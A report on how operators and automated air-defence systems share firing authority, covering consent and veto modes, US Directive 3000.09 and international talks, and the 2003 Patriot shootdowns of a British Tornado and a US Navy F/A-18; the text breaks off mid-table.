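# Human-machine interfaces in weapons control: unclear authority between operator and machine, and unintended firing

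## How humans and machines share control of a weapon

A weapon's human-machine interface consists of the screens, buttons, alarms and software through which people watch and direct it. As Puscas explains in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, an interface lets the operator monitor a weapon, change its settings, and deactivate or override it. The gunner on an early anti-aircraft gun saw an aeroplane, aimed and fired, and had little automation to override. The operator of a modern air-defence battery sees a symbol on a screen, while a computer calculates the object's position, speed and likely identity. On some settings the computer will also launch a missile unless somebody stops it.

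*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), written for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, traces how air defense crews came to share control with computers. Gun crews fired at whatever threatened them, with little coordination between units. Missiles cost too much to fire in large numbers, so someone had to choose which unit would fire one missile, or at most two, at each bomber. Computers first carried the messages between units and later recommended which unit should fire at which bomber. Patriot, an American missile system that entered service in the 1980s, had engagement logic built into the weapon itself.

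As the equipment changed, the operator's job went from doing the task by hand to supervisory control, which means watching an automated process and intervening when necessary. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described such jobs, in workplaces generally, as combining "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". This combination is a problem when the automated process can launch a missile.

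### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the use of a weapon against a target, from the decision to fire until impact or abort. Much of what determines the outcome happens before that decision, so this description starts with the radar. The Patriot missile system, covered by the U.S. Army field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), illustrates the whole sequence.

After people choose where to place the battery and which way its radar faces, detection is automatic. The radar sends out pulses and picks up their echoes, and the computer links successive echoes into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed, classification and identity. The operator sees the track as a symbol and can call up the data behind it.

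Classification means working out what an object is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The computer infers this largely from how the object flies. Identification means working out whose it is. The machine sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with failed equipment doesn't reply either. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how, in both steps, people add outside information and context and apply the rules of engagement, the orders on when a crew may use force. For example, a crew member may know that friendly jets are returning along that route, which the radar cannot show. Patriot crews can choose automatic or manual identification, and this setting is separate from the one that governs firing.

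According to *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the computer evaluates every track, determines which ones are hostile and threatening, ranks them in the order the battery should engage them, and shows the operators the result. Depending on the mode, it then engages or waits for a command, and the operator can override any automatic engagement. The operator's task is therefore to accept or reject the computer's choices, not to find threats.

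Control then returns to the computer, which selects a launcher and sends it the launch command and the missile's first turn. The operator can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley explains that the PAC-3 version of the Patriot missile turns on its own seeker as it approaches the intended target. It then steers toward what the seeker finds, which may not be the tracked object the crew chose.

### Consent, veto and the loop

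The most important feature of the decision step is what happens if the operator does nothing. Under control by consent, which Patriot crews know as semi-automatic mode, the weapon fires only if an operator authorises the shot. Under control by veto, or automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so a minute's inattention can allow a shot that control by consent would have prevented, even if the operator and the screen are the same.

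Requiring the operator's consent to fire is often the safer option against aircraft, because a friendly aircraft mistaken for an enemy is spared if authorisation is late or missing. Against a ballistic missile, the same lapse lets the warhead through. Hawley, who is not enthusiastic about automatic mode, accepts that missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to work through directly. The choice between consent and veto determines which mistake is risked when the operator is slow, so it should depend on the type of threat. A veto also works only if the system lets the operator intervene. Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement logic while it runs.

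Policy debates use different terms for nearly the same distinction. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) classifies systems by the human's position relative to the machine's "loop" of sensing and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it keeps operating under supervision until someone stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can supervise the machine and intervene if it fails. A 2026 opinion article on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief uses much the same definitions.

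Labels such as "human in the loop" also leave out how much of the work the human does. A battery qualifies if one step in seven is human, such as pressing a button before launch, whether that person worked out the target's identity or read it off the screen. Avengers, a Ukrainian targeting platform that The Cipher Brief describes, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds. It fires nothing and humans validate its targets, so it has a human in the loop, but 12,000 a week is about one every 50 seconds, day and night. The Octopus interceptor drone needs no approval for each incoming drone it destroys. The article argues that waiting for approvals during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Whether that is true depends on how reliably the interceptor distinguishes hostile drones from anything else in the air, which the labels don't show.

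People also exercise some control away from the console. Puscas notes that they do this by restricting the types of target a weapon may attack and the area in which it may operate. These limits still apply if a tired operator's attention lapses.

### Ten levels and four stages

Researchers have finer tools, and the best known of them comes from undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and divided the work between person and computer into ten levels. Hawley and colleagues apply the scale to air defence in a version that they adapted from Sheridan's restatement of 1992. In outline it runs:

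1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers the full range of possible actions.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion once the operator approves.
6. It allows limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always reports to the operator afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to report.
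10. It does everything and takes no account of the operator.

The scale places consent, at level 5, only one level below veto. It also covers several different things. Levels 2 to 4 are about how many options the operator sees, levels 5 and 6 are about permission, and levels 7 to 9 are about what the operator learns after the machine has acted.

Hawley and colleagues, following Sheridan, also distinguish sharing control from trading it. A human and a computer share control when each handles a different part of the job at the same time. They trade control when one hands the job to the other, as when a Patriot operator switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode for a ballistic missile. Sharing requires the designer to decide who does which task, while the difficulty in trading is knowing when to hand the job over and when to take it back.

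Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, stopped asking for one number per system. They split a task into four stages and let each have its own level, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, place on this model THAAD, the American system for intercepting ballistic missiles at high altitude. Set against the steps of an engagement, their placement looks like this:

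| Stage | Steps of the engagement | Automation in THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Detect, track | Relatively high |
| Information analysis | Classify, identify | Relatively high |
| Decision and action selection | Decide what to engage, and in what order | Relatively high |
| Action implementation | Fire, abort | Low |

THAAD rates about level 5 on the ten-level scale, since the computer selects and a person releases. A crew that finds and identifies every target itself and gets one suggestion from a computer at the end would get the same rating, but the four-stage profile distinguishes the two arrangements.

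Unlike the single number, it also raises the question of how much THAAD's crew helps work out a decision. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that machines could take over the two information stages almost entirely if they were reliable. For lethal decisions they wanted only moderate automation, so that the operator would help work out the decision and also make the final choice. THAAD's crew plainly makes the final choice, but its part in working out the decision is harder to judge because selection is already so automated.

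Some experiments support treating the stages differently. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report a 1990 study by Crocoll and Coury, who gave people an air-defence task and an imperfect computer aid. Some participants received only status information about a target, while others received a recommended identification. When the aid was wrong, performance suffered more among those who received recommendations. Rovira and colleagues found the same pattern in 2007 with a simulated ground battle, in which the aid was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time. When it was right, recommendations improved accuracy more than information alone did, and they shortened decision times. When it was wrong, accuracy fell sharply among people with recommendations but held up among those with only information. These were simulations, and the participants were in no danger. Still, the results suggest that automating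 the recommendation speeds up decisions but encourages automation bias, the habit of following a machine's cue instead of checking other evidence.

### Where the authority boundary becomes unclear

The authority boundary separates what the machine may do by itself from what requires a human act. Both software and orders set this boundary, and they do not always set it in the same place. The boundary is unclear when the official division of authority differs from the one in practice, or when operators understand it differently. This happens in four ways, and more than one can be present at once.

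The operator may not know which mode the weapon is in. For example, an operator starting a shift might wait for a launch prompt, unaware that the previous shift left the system in automatic mode. Waiting would be correct in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it is a mode error, an action suited to a different mode from the one the system is in.

The same command can have different effects depending on the state of the system. For example, if a commander orders power restored to a gun so that the crew can test it, the gun may open fire because the computer has already assigned it a target. According to Hawley, something similar happened before a Patriot missile shot down a U.S. Navy F-18 in 2003.

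An operator may have the right to refuse but lack the time or the information to use it. For example, a console might give its operator four seconds to reject a launch and show only a red symbol marked "hostile". Scharre calls approval without enough information "pro forma". He compares a veto with too little time to handing someone the steering wheel of a self-driving car at motorway speed in dense traffic, which gives only the illusion of control.

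Finally, several people or machines may each rely on another to do the checking. For example, a battery operator may assume that headquarters has compared the track with the day's flight plans, while headquarters assumes that the battery has done so and the software treats the absence of objections as agreement.

These failures need different remedies. A large mode indicator helps the operator who came on shift at midnight, but not the one who has four seconds to decide. When approvers rely too much on each other, adding another may make the problem worse by giving each of them one more person to rely on.

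### Unintended engagements and mistaken attacks

An unintended engagement is the use of force against something the responsible humans did not intend to attack. The broader definition in the U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, which Scharre quotes, also includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The clearest example is a missile that launches while everyone believes the system is on hold.

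A deliberate attack on a wrongly identified target differs from an unintended firing because a person chooses to attack. Someone examined a track, believed it was a bomber and chose to destroy it, but the aircraft was an airliner. Better evidence about the target would have done more to prevent the attack than a clearer division of authority.

In practice the two are hard to separate, partly because the word "intend" is ambiguous. The officer who destroyed the airliner intended to hit that track but not to hit an airliner. The directive refers to persons or objects that human operators "did not intend to be the targets", and that wording can be read either way.

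It is harder to classify a firing as intended or unintended when the machine identifies the target. In 2003 a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. Hawley notes that self-defence made the engagement permissible. Insofar as the crew intended anything, they intended to destroy a missile, but there was none. The same problem arises when an operator with four seconds to decide lets a launch go ahead because the symbol is red. Formally, that is a deliberate attack on a misidentified target, but an investigator who classifies it that way will look for an error of perception by an operator who could see only a label.

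## What the rules require of human control

Anyone who designs or assesses a weapon's controls has to find out which rules apply and then turn them into requirements that a weapon can pass or fail. The second step is harder because official rules use terms such as "appropriate" judgement and "context-appropriate" control, and two honest assessors could watch the same crew and disagree about whether it meets the standard.

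### What the American directive demands

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (2023). It replaced a 2012 version, which a working group led by Scharre (2023) drafted. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate levels", as the Arms Control Association noted, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new text a missed opportunity to clarify the old one's ambiguities. The directive also doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made that point about the 2012 version, and the 2023 version also omits the phrase "human in the loop".

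The directive's definitions are more precise than its central requirement. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It remains autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it, so a battery in automatic mode qualifies. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only what an operator has selected, either an individual target or a "specific target group" such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A whole class of targets doesn't count as a specific group, so a crew that sets its battery to fire at anything the computer classifies as a ballistic missile is operating an autonomous weapon.

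Missiles that find their target with their own seeker after launch, such as Patriot's PAC-3, can still count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximise the chance that the seeker will find only the target the operator chose. Carrying out the operator's choice then depends on where and when the crew fires, because the missile cannot check which target the operator intended.

The directive keeps the core of the 2012 definition of an unintended engagement but now refers to what "commanders or operators" intended, rather than operators alone. The change matters when the two disagree. If a crew deliberately fires at a jet after its commander has ordered it to hold fire, the engagement is unintended on a literal reading of the new definition, because the commander didn't intend it.

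The directive's definition of system failure includes human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes, and the armed services must design weapons to minimise the probability and consequences of failure. A designer therefore can't dismiss a mode error as the operator's fault. The directive defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, and it explicitly rejects seeking the lowest possible risk by never firing. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but doesn't specify those thresholds.

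The directive requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by clearly indicating which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The first requirement comes close to asking designers to display the boundary between the operator's authority and the machine's, and an assessor could reasonably fail a console that hides the current mode. The directive sets no pass mark for any of the three requirements, although a display that a rested operator understands in ten seconds may be useless to a tired one who has only four.

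Weapons must also complete an engagement within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

Training has to cover commanders as well as operators. The services must certify that operators can exercise appropriate judgement, and must ensure that both groups understand what the weapon's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy is trying to deceive it. Including commanders makes sense because someone who never touches the console can cause a weapon to fire by not knowing what state it is in, as with the order to restore power to a gun.

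### Which weapons escape senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering at the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. Before development, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. Before fielding, they verify that interfaces, doctrine and training have been shown to work, and that someone will monitor the weapon for changes that could cause failures. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

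The exemptions apply in many of the situations where unintended firing is most likely. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. Neither do operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack, as long as they engage "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. A battery that shoots down ballistic missiles over an air base in automatic mode seems to fit this second exemption exactly. An incoming missile is plainly materiel, but the directive relies on the department's dictionary to define the word and doesn't itself specify whether an aircraft with people inside counts.

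Weapons exempt from the senior review must still meet the requirements on interfaces, testing and training, but they go through ordinary acquisition channels without the three officials checking that they do. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive excludes some systems, including mines, cyber capabilities and anything that isn't a weapon system. It covers a targeting aid built into a missile battery, but it doesn't appear to cover a separate decision-support system that only proposes targets, even if the crew always follows its proposals.

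### Whether the 2023 version still applies

The 2023 directive was still in force when President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and called for annual reviews after that. (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains.) The update was still pending in July, when Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for updating the existing definitions instead of starting again. It is unclear whether the revision has been issued since then, so an assessor should ask the department which version is in force before relying on the 2023 text.

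The Pentagon's doctrine on choosing targets, revised in April 2026 but not published, suggests that American policy is moving from consent towards veto, in this report's terms. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried Bloomberg's account, reports that the doctrine describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also raises the possibility that future wars will require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but an official's assurance is easier to withdraw than a directive, and "critical" is open to interpretation.

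In October, C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reported a new command meant to address an acquisition system that can't keep up with technology. The 2023 directive applies to every organisation in the department, so the new command would have to follow it unless a revision exempts it.

A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six principles for responsible AI and encourages real-time monitoring, but it doesn't have the force of a formal instruction, which makes it easier to neglect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later surveyed ten officials working on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would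 monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage and some weren't weapons, so the answers don't prove that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. They suggest that an assessor should ask for the monitoring plan instead of assuming that one exists.

### Britain, the Red Cross and the United Nations

The British equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. It covers military AI from logistics software to weapons and applies the ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022. One of those principles calls for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. JSP 936 also requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, so assessors know whom to ask. On weapons, the ministry's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" and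 accepts that this may mean either real-time supervision or limits set beforehand. A British weapon could therefore comply even if nobody was watching it when it fired, provided people had restricted it tightly enough in advance.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty with firmer limits, one that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Since 2021, it has called for limits on targets, duration and area, and for human supervision that allows timely intervention. Its concern is partly legal, because the laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, which is difficult for someone who can't predict what the weapon will hit.

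States have discussed such a treaty for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, has been drafting a *Rolling text*. The December 2025 version covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention, and nothing in it was agreed until everything was. For human control, the group's draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", a phrase ThePrint quoted from a Reuters report of March 2026.

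The draft became more specific over the year. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* recorded complaints before the March session that language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared. By August the draft again required all three, along with explainability, according to the ICRC (2026). Paragraph 32 prohibited weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. Paragraph 36 required human judgement and control and listed four measures for applying them, which the ICRC welcomed as operational guidance. The chair later circulated a revised draft, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript, so the wording of paragraph 36 may differ in the final report. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the experts reached consensus on elements for an instrument but left open whether it would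 be legally binding.

The convention's Review Conference in Geneva was supposed to decide what to do with that work. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Early on 21 November 2026, the conference instead agreed on a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief as insisting that a binding treaty remains possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that, in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had backed negotiations.

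The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that most others support. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty quickly, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The talks create no new obligation for anyone designing a console in the next two years. The existing laws of war still apply, and the draft indicates what a later rule might require.

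### Control, judgement or command

Advocates of "meaningful human control" want a binding minimum that no government can weaken through interpretation. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without meaningful control over it. The coalition counts the user's "functional understanding" of the system as a key part of that control. On this view, a person who approves a launch without knowing how the computer reached its classification doesn't have meaningful control, regardless of what the console lets them do.

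The United States prefers the term "human judgment", and explained why in a 2018 working paper for the UN experts. It argued that the appropriate level of judgment can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. It also argued that judgment doesn't require manual control, because people exercise it when they decide where, when and why to use a weapon. This argument is strong in the case of air defence, where some ballistic missiles would get through if a treaty required consent for every shot.

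Flexible wording can end up requiring nothing. Hawley makes this criticism of an older American phrase, "positive human control". He argues that nobody ever defined it and that a crew could satisfy it by having someone sit at the console, even if that person could not tell which mode the system was in or what it was about to shoot at.

Replacing "appropriate" with "meaningful" wouldn't answer Hawley's criticism, because "meaningful" is no easier to measure. The main disagreement is over whether some minimum should apply in every context and whether outsiders should be able to enforce it. Flexibility over the amount of automation is reasonable, but a weapons programme knows the targets, speeds and crew for its own weapon, so letting it leave "appropriate" undefined for that weapon is much harder to defend.

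Other work, including a 2026 paper, proposes a third term, "meaningful human command". In Devitt's version, circulated in 2023 as *Meaningful Human Command*, people authorise actions beforehand if events will move too fast or too slowly for anyone to follow attentively. They do this in an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state their wishes about future medical care. The idea suits missile defence, where the important choices come before the attack, but it depends on the directive's author foreseeing the situation. If the directive covers enemy missiles but its author never considered that the computer might mistake a friendly jet for one, the crew still needs a way to stop the shot.

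The dispute between the US government and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, raised the question of who sets the minimum level of human control. Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The difference matters because American policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. Under Hegseth's terms, the department would set its own limits on autonomy and could revise or waive them, whereas changing a contract clause would have required Anthropic's agreement. Anthropic sued after the government tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude and sought to label the company a supply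 chain risk. By the start of October 2026, an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, C4ISRNET reported.

### Turning "able to intervene" into four requirements

Directive 3000.09 requires an operator-supervised weapon to give operators the ability "to intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon has failed. For example, a battery might defend an airfield in automatic mode while friendly jets fly nearby, and its manufacturer might point to a red button and claim compliance. An assessor could replace the quoted phrase with requirements for mode, evidence, time and the button itself. The pass marks below are invented for illustration, and a real programme would have to justify its own.

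Operators who think the weapon is waiting for their consent won't know they need to veto a shot. A rule could therefore require operators to know which mode the weapon is in. To test this, an examiner would freeze a drill at a random moment and ask operators to state the current mode and what the weapon will do if they do nothing. To pass, they would have to give at least 99 correct answers in 100.

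The console must show the operator enough evidence to disagree with the computer, such as the track's height, speed and course, its IFF response and the planned routes of friendly flights. To test this, examiners label friendly jets as hostile in a simulation and give the crew unlimited time to decide. The crew must reject at least 95 of 100 false labels.

The time requirement is that the weapon must warn crews early enough for them to notice the warning, check the evidence and press the button while pressing it still works. If crews finish within 12 seconds on 95 per cent of measured attempts, the warning must come at least 12 seconds before the last moment when the button works. If it comes only eight seconds before, the weapon fails the requirement, and the designer must either provide an earlier warning or narrow the range of targets that the weapon may engage automatically.

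Finally, the stop control must do what the crew expects. One action, from any screen, should block all further launches within a second. It should work even if the main computer has crashed, because the directive explicitly covers system failure. The specification must also state what happens to a missile already in flight. The pass mark is 999 successful stops in 1,000.

A battery could meet all four requirements and still shoot down friendly aircraft. The requirements permit failure rates of 1, 5, 5 and 0.1 per cent, so the crew could fail to stop between 5 per cent of wrongful engagements, if the failures coincide as much as possible, and 11.1 per cent, if they never coincide. If friendly jets made 20,000 flights past the battery during a war and the computer wrongly selected one flight in 1,000, there would be 20 wrongful engagements, and the crew would fail to stop one or two of them.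 The officials who approve the battery would have to decide whether one or two lost jets is an "acceptable level". If it isn't, the assessor can calculate how much stricter the pass marks, or how much more reliable the classifier, would need to be.

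## Deciding who may fire, and what each command does

Tests of whether a crew can stop a shot assume that the crew knows which commands start one. In April 2003 an American officer trying to ready some Patriot launchers gave an order that caused a battery to fire, and the missiles killed a U.S. Navy pilot. The same order would not have launched the missiles if the battery had been in a different mode.

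A designer can look for such orders on paper before anyone builds a console. The designer first lists the settings that affect firing, such as the engagement mode and whether the launchers are on standby or ready. Each combination of settings is one state of the weapon. For each state, the designer writes down who may fire, what the machine will do if nobody acts, and what each available command will do.

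It also helps to note who can change each setting and how easily. *Machine Failing*, a study of how the U.S. military buys and develops software, includes Hawley's recollection of an early Patriot interface so error-prone that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. With a console like that, knowing which officers are allowed to change the mode isn't enough to know which mode the weapon is in.

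Patriot's designers don't seem to have done this work. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reviewed the Army's work on Patriot under MANPRINT, its programme for fitting systems to soldiers. He found that designers and testers had paid little explicit attention to which functions the automation left to the operators, or to whether people could reasonably perform them.

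### Where the automatic mode came from

When Hawley asked one of the manufacturer's engineers about the origin of Patriot's automatic mode, the engineer said its logic came from Safeguard, the first American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. After someone gave Safeguard the go-ahead, its computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley considers that reasonable because Safeguard's job was to stop the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly and a wasted interceptor would have mattered far less than a missed warhead.

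Patriot looks for its targets lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley calls its engagement logic "brittle", meaning that it can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases, which are common at those altitudes. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, compared with nine ballistic missiles that Patriot had to engage. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot batteries had tracked every flight, they would have classified friendly aircraft about 2.5 million times. Even if the computer mistook an aircraft for a missile only once in a million classifications, it would have reported two or three false missiles in addition to the nine real ones.

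When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Some people in the Army had wanted automatic to be the normal mode, but Hawley and his colleagues had argued that it was unsuitable against aircraft. The mode stayed because it was already available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergency.

The emergency was the 1991 Gulf War. Upgrades had given Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds because semi-automatic mode gave too little help in such fast engagements. In a letter in Armed Forces Journal's *Controlling armed robots* (2011), Hawley says that the official position against automatic mode lasted until the war. From then until 2003, the Army believed it could use the mode safely against missiles, although tests showed that the computer sometimes misclassified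 tracks.

The Gulf War was weak evidence for that belief. A congressional investigation concluded that Patriot had destroyed no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). Hawley also heard of several near misses in which automatic mode almost made a battery fire on friendly aircraft. No friendly aircraft was lost, and the Army drew confidence from the result. Hawley summarized the lesson that the Patriot community passed on to its crews as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

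Hawley describes a drift towards supervisory control over 25 years, as each upgrade added some automation to deal with a new threat. Nobody appears to have decided after 1991 that the operator's job was now to supervise a machine. Such drift is especially dangerous for the boundary between the operator's authority and the machine's, because there is never an obvious time to redefine it.

### The Tornado

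On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board of inquiry, is the most detailed public account of what followed.

The ground crew had checked the second jet's encrypted IFF before the engines started and found it working. But the board found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any IFF query during its mission. It thought the most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The two men on board had no reason to follow the procedures for flying home without IFF.

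The Patriot battery that detected the jet was watching for ballistic missiles. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was on its own, without the wider picture of the airspace. The term doesn't refer to the computer's mode. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. It could send the encrypted query, but the Tornado didn't reply.

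As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available around the world, not just the few that Iraq might have had. The symbol on the screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery. FlightGlobal reports that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time. According to the board, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It launched, and its missile struck the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing both men aboard.

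It is unclear which mode the battery was in. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, the crew chose to launch, but Hawley's letter treats both 2003 shootdowns as failures of automatic mode. Hawley also puts the decision time at under ten seconds, while the board put it at one minute. The two figures may be measured from different moments.

The crew's authority to fire, at least, was clear. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules of engagement. But that authority depended on how the computer classified the target. The Defense Science Board notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, although it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. A descending jet was therefore outside the battery's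 role until the computer classified it as a missile, at which point the crew could destroy it without asking anyone. A description of who may fire has to cover this case and state who checks the classification when permission to fire depends on it.

Central Command blamed the misidentification on the jet's IFF transponder. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, including the broad criteria, the rules of engagement, the missing codes and crew training. The board's list is more useful to a designer because transponders will keep failing, and the battery has to cope with those failures.

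### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, batteries therefore put their launchers on standby but left their computers in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target, but the battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from the Karbala area in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened next, using a summary that Central Command released. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it, and each report made everyone more confident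 in the others.

The reports probably deserved less weight than they got. Hawley says the missile track was false and investigators later traced it to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries placed close together had picked up one another's radar signals, and their computers had then matched the false targets to real aircraft. If he is right, the same interference could easily lead a second battery to repeat the first one's mistake. There had been plenty of warning. CBS-11 (2004), a television station whose reporters had been with Patriot batteries in Kuwait, reported hundreds of false missile tracks.

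The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at the battalion's command post, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to be prepared. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the computer already had a target, so the first available launcher fired. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that White radioed that he had seen two launches and tried to evade. He had less than ten seconds. There was no ballistic missile, and Hawley thinks the interceptors' seekers found the F/A-18 because it happened to be nearby.

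Accounts of the order differ. The official summary, as quoted by NBC News, states that the command centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that people violated the procedures for obtaining that status. This fits Hawley's version, in which the order concerned the launchers' condition. The Washington Post, paraphrasing the same summary, reported an order to launch two missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation that works for the U.S. Navy, in which the Patriot operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire without independently examining the evidence. If so, the system fired with the operator's consent, and the failure was overtrust in the computer.

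Hawley's version seems stronger. He led the Army's study of the human causes, his team read the boards' documents, and his account explains why the official summary emphasizes launch status. Parts of the record are still secret, though, so the CNA may know something he left out. A designer should fix the command in either case, because even if an operator did approve this shot, an order to get ready could have fired the next one.

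### The table that would have exposed the problem

Hawley describes two engagement modes and two launcher settings for Patriot. Together they give four possible states when the computer has classified a track as a ballistic missile and selected it as a target.

| Engagement mode | Launchers | Human acts still needed before a missile launches | Effect of "Bring your launchers to ready" |
|---|---|---|---|
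| Semi-automatic | Standby | Two: ready a launcher, then authorise the shot | Prepares the launchers |
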